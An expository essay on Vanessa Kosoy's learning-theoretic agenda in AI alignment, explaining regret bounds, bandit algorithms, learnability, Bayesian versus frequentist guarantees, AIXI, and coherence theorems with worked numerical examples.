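# Regret bounds and learnability theorems as a test of progress in AI alignment theory

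## Regret, learnability and two kinds of theorem about agents

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Vanessa Kosoy set it out in 2018 and restated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). It aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, precise enough that a researcher could model an AI design and prove it aligned or unaligned. It takes most of its tools from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data a program needs to perform well. Its idea of a good result also comes from learning theory and is a guarantee about an agent that starts out ignorant and learns. Other alignment theorists prove theorems about ideal reasoners, which are agents or predictors defined by what it would be best to do or believe, with little or no account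 of the computation and learning time required.

Kosoy came to the subject from industry. When she appeared on the podcast AXRP (2021), she had spent more than fifteen years in software engineering and about five in alignment research. She was formerly a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that did much of the early mathematical work on alignment. Her online profile now lists her as research lead at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, director of AI research at the nonprofit ALTER, and a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. In a funding proposal for CORAL, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she says the eventual aim is to prove formally that alignment protocols work under clear assumptions.

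Theorems offer a way to judge progress in alignment theory when direct tests are unavailable. Engineers can judge a bridge design by building the bridge, but alignment theory has no comparable finished product, and much of it concerns systems more capable than any that researchers can test today. Kosoy compares the theorems to security proofs in cryptography. Proving a protocol secure does not by itself make anyone safe, but it reduces the problem to checking a list of assumptions. Almost any set of definitions yields some theorems, so a field that counts them as progress needs a way to tell which ones bear on its problem. Kosoy's answer relies heavily on a quantity called regret.

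### Agents, environments and rewards

At each time step an agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. The history is the record of everything so far. A policy is a rule that assigns to each history an action, or a probability to each possible action, and it describes all of the agent's behaviour. An environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of every possible history, and therefore the agent's expected total reward.

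The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each action, or "arm", gives a reward drawn from its own fixed probability distribution, whatever the agent did earlier. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a primer on the theory behind Kosoy's later work, uses the example of a bird facing three levers that release seeds with different, unknown frequencies. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the examples of a news site picking a headline for each visitor and a shop picking a price for each customer. The learner sees only the result of the arm it pulled, so it has to use some pulls to learn about the other arms (exploring) instead of pulling the one that currently looks best (exploiting).

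A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state, such as a robot's position in a building. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Actions can now affect later rewards as well as the immediate one, so the agent has to plan. The same primer proves that every environment becomes an MDP if the state is the whole history. However, that MDP may have infinitely many states, and the agent never visits any of them twice, so it cannot average over repeated visits. Useful theorems about MDPs therefore rely on a further assumption, usually that the number of states is small.

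### Regret, with two arms

Regret is the reward the agent could have expected had it known the environment from the start, minus the reward it expects while learning. For a policy $\pi$ in a bandit environment $\mu$ over $T$ rounds,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,T) = T\cdot r^*_\mu - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where $r^*_\mu$ is the expected reward of the best arm and $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$.

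Suppose an agent has 10,000 rounds and two arms, one that pays a coin with probability 0.6 and one that pays a coin with probability 0.5. An agent that knew these probabilities would always pull the better arm and expect 6,000 coins. An agent that always pulled the worse arm would expect 5,000, for a regret of 1,000. A third agent doesn't know the probabilities, so it tries each arm 500 times and then stays with whichever paid more. Its 500 trials of the worse arm cost an expected 0.1 coins each, or 50 in total. The worse arm also has about a 0.07% chance of coming out ahead in the trials, in which case the agent loses an expected 0.1 coins in each of the remaining 9,000 rounds. This adds about 0.6, so the expected regret is about 51.

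Changing the number of trials shows the trade-off:

| Trials of each arm | Expected cost of the trials | Chance of keeping the worse arm | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7.7% | 85 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.7% | 36 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.07% | 51 |
| 2,000 | 200 | practically zero | 200 |

Three hundred trials would have been a better choice than 500, but the agent could work this out only if it knew the gap between the arms, which it does not. If one arm always paid and the other never did, 500 trials of the losing arm would waste 500 coins, when a handful of pulls could have shown which arm was better. Slivkins shows that this explore-first method, with a sensible number of trials, has regret that grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ even for the worst-case pair of arms.

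Adaptive methods do better. The standard one, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), tries every arm once and then gives each arm a score: its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often. It always pulls the arm with the highest score. If the optimistic score was accurate, the agent has pulled a good arm. If it was too high, the new result brings it down, and an arm can disappoint only so many times before its score falls below that of a better one. The background chapter of Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gives the bound, for rewards between −1 and +1 and a set $A$ of arms:

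$$\mathrm{Reg} \le 8\sqrt{|A|\,T\ln T} + 3|A|.$$

The bound holds for every bandit with that many arms, including those whose arms are nearly alike. A slightly different algorithm removes the logarithm. The rate can't be improved further, because for any policy and any $T$, some bandit has regret of at least $\tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt{|A|T}$. No policy can reliably distinguish arms whose payoffs differ by much less than $1/\sqrt{T}$ during the run.

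### Why square-root growth means learning

In a two-armed bandit, each pull of the worse arm adds the difference between the arms' expected rewards to the regret. Expected regret is therefore that difference multiplied by the expected number of pulls of the worse arm, so a bound on regret also limits that number.

On the thesis's scale, where a coin counts +1 and no coin counts −1, the gap in the example is 0.2. Over a million rounds, the UCB bound is about 42,000, which allows at most 210,000 bad pulls, or 21% of the total. The limit falls to 2.4% over a hundred million rounds and 0.27% over ten billion. Total regret keeps rising because the agent is never quite certain and keeps checking. But when regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, average regret per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the share of wrong choices shrinks with it. An agent that had learned nothing would keep making the same share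 of mistakes, and its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. Theorists therefore treat sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than $T$, as the formal version of "the agent learns the environment".

The same formula is uninformative for short runs. At 10,000 rounds it allows a regret of about 3,440, though the agent would lose only 2,000 by pulling the worse arm every time. In the worked example, the bound stays above the largest possible loss until roughly 33,000 rounds. A second theorem in the thesis gives a tighter bound when the arms differ clearly, because that bound grows only with the logarithm of time and is inversely proportional to the gap between the arms. Over a million rounds it limits pulls of the worse arm to about 1.1%. The growth rate of a regret bound is usually informative, but the constants are often far too pessimistic to predict how an algorithm will perform in a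 particular run.

In an MDP the comparison is with the best policy rather than the best arm, and the agent may have no final round. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, handles this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward $n$ steps ahead by $\gamma^n$. Writing $U_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_n \gamma^n r_n$ for the discounted reward, she defines regret as

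$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,\gamma) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}[U_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U_\gamma].$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of the agent's life, and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ turns the total into something like an average per step. Learning means this regret goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### Learnable classes and the data they demand

Any single environment is trivial to "learn". The policy that always pulls the left arm has zero regret wherever the left arm is best, and it has learned nothing. What gives the word its content is the demand that one algorithm cope with many possibilities. A hypothesis class $H$ is the set of possible environments over which a guarantee holds, and it is learnable if some algorithm's average regret per step goes to zero whichever member is true:

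$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,T)}{T} = 0 \quad \text{for every } \mu \in H.$$

The algorithm may depend on $H$ but not on $\mu$.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that every class of bandits is learnable. An agent can play the arm with the best average so far and occasionally try the others, less often over time. For richer environments, the rule of thumb is that a class is learnable if no short run of mistakes loses much value in any of its environments. This excludes traps, which are actions that permanently forfeit a substantial part of the value still attainable.

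The definition sets a lenient standard for speed. Regret that grew like $T/\ln T$ would satisfy it, although the average loss would still be 0.07 units per round after a million rounds and nearly 0.04 after a trillion. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use a stricter requirement, that regret stay below some constant times $T^p$ with $p$ less than 1. Alexander Appel is Kosoy's main collaborator on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that model their environment only in part.

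Sample complexity is the amount of data or interaction an agent needs to reach a stated level of performance. A regret bound gives an upper limit on it. If regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, then average regret is below $\varepsilon$ once $T \ge C^2/\varepsilon^2$, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the experience. The two-armed example shows where the square comes from. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that an agent will pick the better arm with 99% confidence after $2\ln(100)/\Delta^2$ trials of each, where $\Delta$ is the gap in their payout probabilities. For a gap of 0.1 that is 922 trials of each arm (about 265 would do in practice), and for a gap of 0.01 it is more than 92,000.

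All of these guarantees assume that the true environment belongs to $H$. Learning theorists call a setting realizable when this assumption holds and nonrealizable when it fails. For example, a slot machine whose owner adjusts the odds after watching the customer lies outside every class of bandits, so the UCB theorem does not apply to it. Appel and Kosoy regard realizability as unrealistic for any agent in the physical world, since an exact description of that world would need an astronomically large state space and far more computation than the agent has. They propose making each hypothesis a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution.

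### Good on average, or good in every environment

Learnability says nothing about how plausible each environment is. A prior does: it assigns each member $\mu$ of the class a probability $\zeta(\mu)$ before the agent has seen any data. With a prior in hand one can average regret over the whole class,

$$\mathrm{BReg}(\pi,\zeta,T) = \sum_{\mu\in H} \zeta(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,T),$$

and the policy that makes this Bayesian regret as small as possible is Bayes-optimal. Equivalently, it earns the highest expected reward when one averages the environments according to the prior. A frequentist guarantee, by contrast, has to hold in each environment of the class separately.

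The two can disagree sharply. Take the arms from before, and suppose the agent is 99% sure that the left one pays 0.6 and the right one 0.5, with a 1% chance that it is the other way round. A policy of pulling left for all 10,000 rounds has zero regret in the likely case and 1,000 in the unlikely one. Its average is 10. The explore-first policy scores about 51 in both cases, so on average the policy that never learns wins easily, and it fails completely in one of the two worlds. (The Bayes-optimal policy does better than either. A long run of mediocre results on the left would gradually persuade it to switch.)

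For learnable classes the disagreement fades with time. Regret is never negative, so no single term of the sum can exceed the total, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,T) \le \frac{\mathrm{BReg}(\pi,\zeta,T)}{\zeta(\mu)}.$$

If average regret per round goes to zero under the prior, it also goes to zero in every environment to which the prior gives nonzero probability. The 2025 primer therefore states that when a countable class is learnable, Bayes-optimal policies learn it under any prior that gives every environment in the class nonzero probability.

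This can take a long time because of the division by $\zeta(\mu)$. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy proves a bound on average over $N$ equally likely hypotheses, then converts it into a bound for each hypothesis by multiplying by a further factor of $N$. That is tolerable for a handful of hypotheses. But an environment with prior probability $2^{-100}$ would multiply the bound by $2^{100}$, and the guarantee would be informative only after an impractically long time.

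Finding the Bayes-optimal policy is also usually computationally intractable, while UCB needs only a running average and a count for each arm. *Performance guarantees* concludes that theorists should prefer statements about every policy with low regret to statements about the one optimal policy, because a real algorithm might plausibly achieve low regret but will hardly ever be optimal.

### AIXI

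The standard ideal reasoner is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is Bayes-optimal for the Solomonoff prior, a very broad prior that covers every computer program that could serve as an environment, taking the agent's actions as input and producing observations and rewards as output. A program of length $\ell$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. This formalizes Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations deserve more credence. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it, because the calculation ranges over all programs and no general method can determine what each of them will eventually do.

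Kosoy starts her agenda from AIXI because it combines in one definition the things she thinks an intelligent agent must do: build models from a state of ignorance, prefer simple ones, and plan. She treats its shortcomings as the problems to solve. One is that AIXI's optimality holds by definition and only on average. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior, and AIXI scores highest on this measure because it is defined to maximize expected reward under the same prior. The ranking of all other policies depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and Kosoy points out that no useful theorem limits this dependence.

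The result about learnable classes also gives no guarantee for AIXI, because the class of all computable environments contains traps, and no policy has sublinear regret in every environment in the class. The class also excludes any environment that contains a second AIXI, since such an environment is uncomputable. If two AIXI agents met, each would therefore face a world missing from its own hypotheses. A theorem about AIXI can establish what an agent with unlimited computing power and this prior would choose, but AIXI's definition does not determine how much experience the agent would need before it chose well in its actual environment.

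## The case for requiring guarantees about learning agents

Kosoy's central claim, made in 2018, is that proving an AI system aligned means proving a suitable regret bound for it. If the reward measures what the user wants, such a bound also limits how much the user loses by relying on an agent that still has to learn. This is not trivial, because the agents Kosoy has in mind can't observe the correct reward after every action. They must learn what the user wants from instructions, examples or corrections, while also learning how the world works.

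Each hypothesis then has two parts: an environment $\mu$, and a utility function $u$ that scores whole histories by the user's values. Regret becomes

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,u)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[u],$$

and an alignment guarantee is a theorem that this quantity stays small for every pair $(\mu,u)$ in the hypothesis class.

In a toy case, an AI assistant serves one drink every morning for 1,000 mornings. The user always wants tea or always wants coffee, and each correct drink is worth 1. If the assistant never receives any information about the user's preference, every policy has an expected regret of at least 500 in one of the two cases. Now suppose the assistant can ask before the first morning, and each question subtracts 0.1 from its total. The user answers correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Asking once and trusting the answer gives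 an expected regret of about 100. Asking nine times and following the majority reduces it to about 1.8, whichever drink the user prefers. This is a very small alignment guarantee, and it depends entirely on the questions, because without them even a more intelligent assistant couldn't get its worst-case regret below 500.

Kosoy also hoped in 2018 that the right regret bound would serve as a definition of intelligence, by which she means the ability to choose effectively in pursuit of goals in a world one doesn't fully know. Any agent that satisfied the bound would count as intelligent, and having certain values would mean being intelligent with respect to those values. She conjectured that natural concepts have useful mathematical theories and that intelligence is one of them. (Nobody expects such a theory of Rococo architecture.)

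The usefulness of such a definition depends mostly on its hypothesis class, and Kosoy has not settled which class to use. No agent qualifies if the class contains every computable environment, because some environments contain traps, but a thermostat qualifies if the class contains only rooms that need heating. Her claim about alignment could hold without the definition, though. In a 2018 discussion, she granted that regret bounds would still help guarantee the transfer of human knowledge and values to an AI even if theorists defined intelligence in some other way.

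### Moving doubt onto stated assumptions

Kosoy takes security proofs in cryptography as the model for what a theorem about alignment can achieve. Such a proof typically shows that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some problem that everyone who tried has failed to solve. Michael Rabin published a simple example in 1979. The public key is a large number $n$, the product of two secret primes. The sender squares the message and transmits the remainder after division by $n$, so an eavesdropper has to find a square root modulo $n$. Rabin proved that anyone with a fast method for this could also factor $n$. They would pick a random number, square it, and apply the method to the result. About half the time, the method would return a root unrelated to the original number, and the difference between the two would share a factor with $n$. With $n = 77$, the squares of 10 and 45 both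 leave remainder 23, and their difference, 35, shares the factor 7 with 77.

Even with the proof, factoring might turn out to be easy, or the attacker might have powers that the theorem does not allow for. Rabin's scheme has the second weakness, because an attacker who can persuade the owner to decrypt a few chosen messages can use the procedure above to recover the primes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions a more ordinary failure, in which the protocol is secure but someone uses a birthday as the password.

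The guarantee in the drinks example similarly assumes that the user's errors are independent. If a polite user who prefers coffee says "tea" every time, nine answers mislead the agent as much as one, and its regret is about 1,000. The proof doesn't prevent this, but writing it requires stating the assumption, which makes the politeness problem fairly easy to spot.

Kosoy doesn't require a proof of every step. In December 2023 she told the interviewer Will Petillo that arguments resting on well-supported conjectures would be enough, as they are in cryptography. In 2018 she also allowed heuristics in the final design, provided that their failure would leave the AI less capable but still aligned.

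The analogy with cryptography is weaker for the assumptions themselves. "Factoring is hard" is a short mathematical statement that many people have spent decades trying to refute. The assumptions behind an alignment theorem concern people and the physical world, and Kosoy expects that checking them may take physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Cryptographers also have precise definitions of security, while alignment researchers still disagree about what "aligned" should mean. With a proof, alignment researchers would still know where to look, but they would have more to check than cryptographers do.

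Kosoy told Petillo that testing AI systems and extrapolating, the obvious alternative to requiring guarantees, could fail because a trend measured on existing systems may break at an unseen phase transition, or developers may switch to algorithms that behave differently. She compared the situation with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet and so gives scientists a basis for forecasting beyond the observed range. With only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, people could argue about the cause indefinitely. Trial and error also becomes unusable once an error can kill everyone. She wants experiments and theory to inform each other, and thinks extra effort should go to theory because it has fallen behind.

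Theory also extrapolates badly when its assumptions are wrong, as an example from the same interview shows. Theorists have proved that training neural networks is intractable for arbitrary data, yet training often succeeds on real problems. Anyone who had relied on those theorems would have predicted failure. Kosoy attributes the success to some simple property of real-world data that the theory doesn't yet describe. That may well be right, but researchers knew there was something to explain because training had worked in practice.

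### Why doing well on average may not be enough

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues for a frequentist guarantee, one that holds in each environment of the class, in addition to Bayes-optimality. Someone who accepts the need for theorems might still consider Bayes-optimality enough.

She begins by defining learning. In her definition, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. An agent therefore learns which of several hypotheses is true by converging on optimal behaviour for the true one, whichever it is, and this is exactly what a frequentist guarantee requires. The definition has the advantage of applying to any agent, since it doesn't require anyone to find beliefs inside a neural network.

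Kosoy's definition has some odd consequences as an account of learning in general. A beginner who knows every rule of chess still plays far from optimally, so on this definition the beginner hasn't learned the rules. An agent whose rewards never depend on the capital of France counts as having learned it, even if the agent has never encountered the name. The definition doesn't distinguish between knowing a fact, having the computing power to exploit it, and having any use for it. It is better read as a choice of what to measure than as a discovery about learning. That choice may be acceptable for alignment, since the user cares how the assistant behaves, and a correct belief that never affects its behaviour doesn't help the user.

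Her next argument is that a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over an ensemble of possible universes, but we live in only one, and good average performance alone gives no reason to expect the agent to do well in ours. In 2018 she described a failure she called "Bayesian paranoia", in which an agent thinks that lifting its left arm might send it to hell. Suppose it assigns this a 1% probability and a loss of a million units, and otherwise expects to gain 1,000 units over its life from using the arm. The expected value of lifting the arm is then about −9,000, so the Bayes-optimal agent never lifts it and never gets the evidence that would correct its belief.

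This shows that a Bayes-optimal agent can behave foolishly in the actual world, but not that a frequentist guarantee was available, because the hellish hypothesis contains a trap and no policy has low regret in both worlds. A Bayesian can also reply that if the prior gives our universe a probability of 1%, the agent's regret there is at most 100 times its average regret under the prior, which a long-lived agent could tolerate.

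The argument depends on how much weight the prior gives to the actual world. Kosoy regards realizability as unrealistic and thinks the weight is usually zero. She told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that Bayesian predictions converge on the truth when one hypothesis is exactly right, but that there is no general guarantee otherwise. Classical regret bounds also assume realizability, so the argument undermines them along with AIXI, and it favours only guarantees that can hold when the agent's description of the world is incomplete.

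The remaining argument for frequentist guarantees is about evolution. Natural selection shaped humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some guarantee that holds across very different environments. In 2018 she argued that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a bundle of unrelated tricks, each fitted to an ancestral problem, also worked for modern ones. But trial and error could plausibly have hit on a simple general algorithm, if one exists, and competence at tasks like rocket design would follow.

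An intermediate possibility is that intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little across a broad range of tasks. Kosoy found this plausible, though she suspected that only a few of the innovations would matter for coarse measures, such as whether computing time grows polynomially. The evidence is also less varied than it looks, because foraging and programming take place under the same physics, and programmers designed their languages for human minds and could draw on generations of accumulated knowledge. The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor has argued that evolution may simply have selected a prior that suits our world. A frequentist guarantee would explain human versatility, but so would a good prior, so Kosoy's description of the evidence as a "hint" seems about right.

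### Enough data in a practical time

Kosoy's argument from feasibility relies less on contested ideas about intelligence. If a plan for alignment depends on an AI learning human values, someone must show that the AI will receive enough information to learn them within a practical time. In the drinks example, learning took nine questions. She told Petillo that more complex concepts need more data, that human values are very complex, and that an AI strong enough to defend people against dangerous AIs would have to generalize far beyond the human behaviour it learned from.

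Recent work gives exact answers to simplified versions of this question. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a system that generates several responses to a prompt and has to pick a good one. Every response is either good or bad, and the true rule for telling them apart belongs to a known class of reward functions. The system trains on lists of responses with the good ones marked. If at least a tenth of the responses to each prompt are good, generating 47 is enough for a 99% chance that at least one is good, but learning to recognize a good one is harder.

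Whether this is possible depends on a quantity that Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension. For $d$ triples, each made of a prompt and two responses, there are $2^d$ ways to label one response in each triple good and the other bad. If the class contains a reward function for every labeling, then knowing the labels for some triples doesn't help predict the others. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which such a set of triples exists, and the main theorem is that a class is learnable exactly when this number is finite. A class of a million reward functions has a dimension of at most 19, because 20 triples would need 1,048,576 functions. The class of all possible reward functions on infinitely many prompts has infinite dimension, so no finite amount of feedback is enough to learn it.

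*Alignment via Generalization (2026)* studies how many proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what people want, a learner must see before it does well on a whole family of them. Each proxy has its own loss function, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable performance. The resulting guarantees depend on how well the family represents the intended objective. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment (2025)* shows that beyond some number of tasks or agents, no method can guarantee alignment efficiently, so designers have to be selective about what they ask for.

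Kosoy also gives a limiting case, in which an agent earns reward only after typing the right 40-bit password and each wrong attempt sends it back to the start. The password adds just 40 bits to the description of the environment, and an agent that knew it could enter it from any position within about 80 steps. An agent that doesn't know it needs more than 500 billion attempts on average. Even though the environment has no traps, no regret bound that grows only polynomially with description length and travel time can hold here. Kosoy proposes treating the password as irreducible chance and requiring only that the agent quickly learn whatever structure it could have inferred. If a person were present and willing to reveal the password, 40 bits of communication would replace all those attempts. A theorist who wants to know whether an AI can learn someone's values therefore has to model both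 what that person can convey to the AI and how well the AI reasons.

This is the strongest of Kosoy's arguments. A theorem about an agent that already has the right beliefs, or has unlimited time to acquire them, can't show whether a finite amount of human feedback is enough. But the argument supports learning guarantees in general, not only regret bounds. Hanneke and colleagues prove a result in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, which limits the error rate after training and ignores mistakes during it. That is enough when mistakes during training are harmless, but regret is the better measure when an agent learns while acting in the world, where its early mistakes cause real harm.

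### How strict the criterion is

Kosoy's texts contain support for two readings of her position. On the stronger one, only guarantees about learning agents count as progress, while the weaker one also counts other results if they help to produce such guarantees.

The strong reading fits how she described her method in 2018. Her main goal was to establish which guarantees intelligent and aligned agents can and should satisfy. She used algorithms mostly to prove that a guarantee is achievable, and had no qualms about discarding them later. The strong reading also fits her treatment of logical induction, an algorithm by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she objects that its guarantee concerns beliefs, though achieving goals is what matters; that the guarantee holds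 only in the limit, with no useful rate of convergence; and that the algorithm learns from a fixed sequence of theorems when it should choose which computations to run. She allows that logical induction might still turn out to be useful.

Even a regret bound can be too weak for Kosoy. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) count a learner as efficient only if it runs in polynomial time and meets the power-law condition on regret that Appel and Kosoy use. Without that condition, an impractically slow algorithm could meet the time limit by postponing its long computations until it had collected enough data.

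But Kosoy is fairly flexible about what form a guarantee takes. In 2018 she expected guarantees other than regret bounds to appear. In 2023 she accepted guarantees that fail on a set of environments with prior probability zero. For groups of agents, she was also willing to accept convergence to a game-theoretic equilibrium or a lower bound on each agent's expected utility.

Her list of results for infra-Bayesianism in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes the strong reading hard to maintain. Only one item is an analysis of regret. The others include a rule for updating imprecise beliefs, a way to represent environments in which another party predicts the agent's choices, and mathematical properties of the objects involved. She also defends the classic theorems that derive expected utility from a few assumptions about rational preference. She treats them as evidence that expected utility is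 a useful model, but gives more weight to the large body of theory built on it. She told Filan that one reason to study agents whose hypotheses omit the true world is "de-confusion", which she listed separately from the wish for provable guarantees.

In the most permissive passage, Kosoy claims that any fundamental question about intelligent agency is relevant to alignment. She argues that if nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI either lacks it and is probably too weak to protect humanity, or has it for reasons nobody understands and is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and unexplained phenomena are likely to make designers miss. Both steps are open to challenge. An AI might manage without some capacity that humans rely on, and engineers often make a component work reliably before anyone can explain it. The larger problem is that the argument applies equally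 to every fundamental question, so researchers can't use it to decide which one to work on, and Kosoy needs the demand for guarantees to make that choice.

The texts support the weaker reading as a standard for research. For a finished design, they support something close to the strong reading, since Kosoy wouldn't accept an AI as provably aligned because its update rule is elegant. Kosoy and Pathak write that known results in learning theory are probably insufficient to solve alignment, and they call their own efficient algorithm a small step.

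The weaker reading can still exclude some results if researchers have to name the guarantee that a result would help to prove. This is easy for the update rule. As Kosoy explained to Filan, an agent whose beliefs are plain credal sets has no consistent way to revise them, and would have to fix its whole policy in advance. The update rule removes this restriction, so it is clearly useful for a theory of agents that learn as they go. The guarantee is harder to name for an interpretation of quantum mechanics that Kosoy's collaborator Gergely Szűcs derived from a later part of the theory. Kosoy described that work to Petillo as a test of whether the framework can clear up philosophical confusion, and she lists it among the agenda's publications alongside her own regret bounds.

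## The case for theorems about ideal reasoners

Many alignment theorists would object to naming in advance the guarantee that a result is meant to help prove. They think nobody yet knows what good reasoning is, even for an agent with unlimited time and memory, and that theorists should settle this before asking how an agent could learn or compute it. Chess is a useful precedent. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end. No computer will ever finish that calculation, but it defines what practical chess programs approximate.

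The Machine Intelligence Research Institute built its early research on a similar idea. According to its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, designing an aligned system requires theory that designing a misaligned one does not, and researchers can work on that theory now. *Agent Foundations*, an overview page on the Alignment Forum, lists some of the open questions, including how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider in full and how it can reason without knowing everything its own beliefs imply. The page mentions infra-Bayesianism as a possible answer to the first, so Kosoy's programme and MIRI's share at least some problems.

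Kosoy agrees that a theory can be useful without providing any bounds. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she points out that engineers reason better about engines once they have concepts such as heat and entropy, even when they aren't doing calculations. Theorems about ideal reasoners might supply similar concepts.

### Coherence theorems

Regret compares expected rewards, so anyone who uses it assumes that an ideal agent should weight the reward of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. An agent could instead consider only the most likely outcome, or only the worst one. Coherence theorems justify the weighted sum by deriving it from conditions on an agent's preferences.

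John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. Their agent chooses between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities, and it meets four conditions. It can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences never run in a circle. No outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else at every probability, however small. Finally, if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still prefers it after someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion (the independence condition). For any such agent there are numbers $u(x)$, one for each outcome, such that it prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ exactly when

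$$\sum_x p(x)\,u(x) > \sum_x q(x)\,u(x).$$

The proof is easy to follow with three outcomes. Suppose a traveller likes a week by the sea best and a week at home least, and is indifferent between a guaranteed week in the mountains and a gamble with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home. We can give the sea a utility of 1, home 0 and the mountains 0.7. She is then offered a ticket with a 40% chance of the mountains, 30% of the sea and 30% of home. Independence lets her replace the mountains with the gamble she values equally, which gives the ticket a 58% chance of the sea. She must therefore prefer it to an even chance of sea or home.

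In 1954, Leonard Savage removed the assumption that probabilities are known. He started from preferences between acts whose results depend on unknown facts. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads treats rain as more than 50% likely. Savage derived both a utility function and a single probability distribution from seven postulates about such preferences.

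Real people often violate these conditions. Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a certain million and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If we set $u(0) = 0$, the first requires $0.11\,u(1)$ to exceed $0.10\,u(5)$, and the second requires the reverse.

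Kosoy doesn't think such findings show that humans lack a utility function. She suspects that much of the research doesn't replicate, and observes that people who learn of an irrational habit tend to change it, which suggests that the habit came from a mistake or limited computing power rather than from what they fundamentally want. Savage, for example, made Allais's choices himself and corrected them after thinking it over. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people the argument for Savage's principle in 1974, most of those who had violated it kept their choices. Kosoy's explanation fits some departures from expected utility better than others.

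She thinks a productive critic should offer a better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve. Her own infra-Bayesian agents depart from Savage's theory because they use a set of probability distributions, whereas Savage derives a single one. But she notes that theorists can recast these agents as expected-utility players in a game against an adversary called Murphy, so the older theory still applies.

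The coherence theorems don't require an agent's beliefs to have any link to the truth. An agent that is certain every coin lands tails can satisfy all of Savage's postulates and lose every bet it makes. The theorems also don't restrict the agent's behaviour much unless someone limits what it may value. As Kosoy points out, every policy maximizes some utility function, such as one that rewards following exactly that policy. The theorems justify using expected utility to define regret, but they give no reason to expect regret to be small.

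### Optimal by whose prior?

AIXI does come with definite beliefs, since its prior weights every program by its length. Solomonoff proved a strong theorem about using this prior for prediction. Suppose a program of $\ell$ bits generates the probabilities of a sequence of zeros and ones. At each step $t$ it gives the next bit a probability $\mu_t$ of being 1, while the weighted mixture of all programs gives it $M_t$. Then

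$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{\ell\ln 2}{2}.$$

The true program makes up at least $2^{-\ell}$ of the mixture, so the mixture always gives the observed data at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that the true program gives it. This limits the mixture's total prediction error. For a program of 100 bits, the sum is below 35, so the mixture's forecasts are wrong by ten percentage points or more at most about 3,500 times on average, however long the sequence runs.

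This is a frequentist guarantee with a definite sample complexity, and it comes from the study of ideal reasoners. It is also far better than the corresponding guarantee for action. A prior probability of $2^{-100}$ can multiply an agent's regret bound by $2^{100}$, but it multiplies a predictor's error bound by only 100. This is because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it forecasts, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

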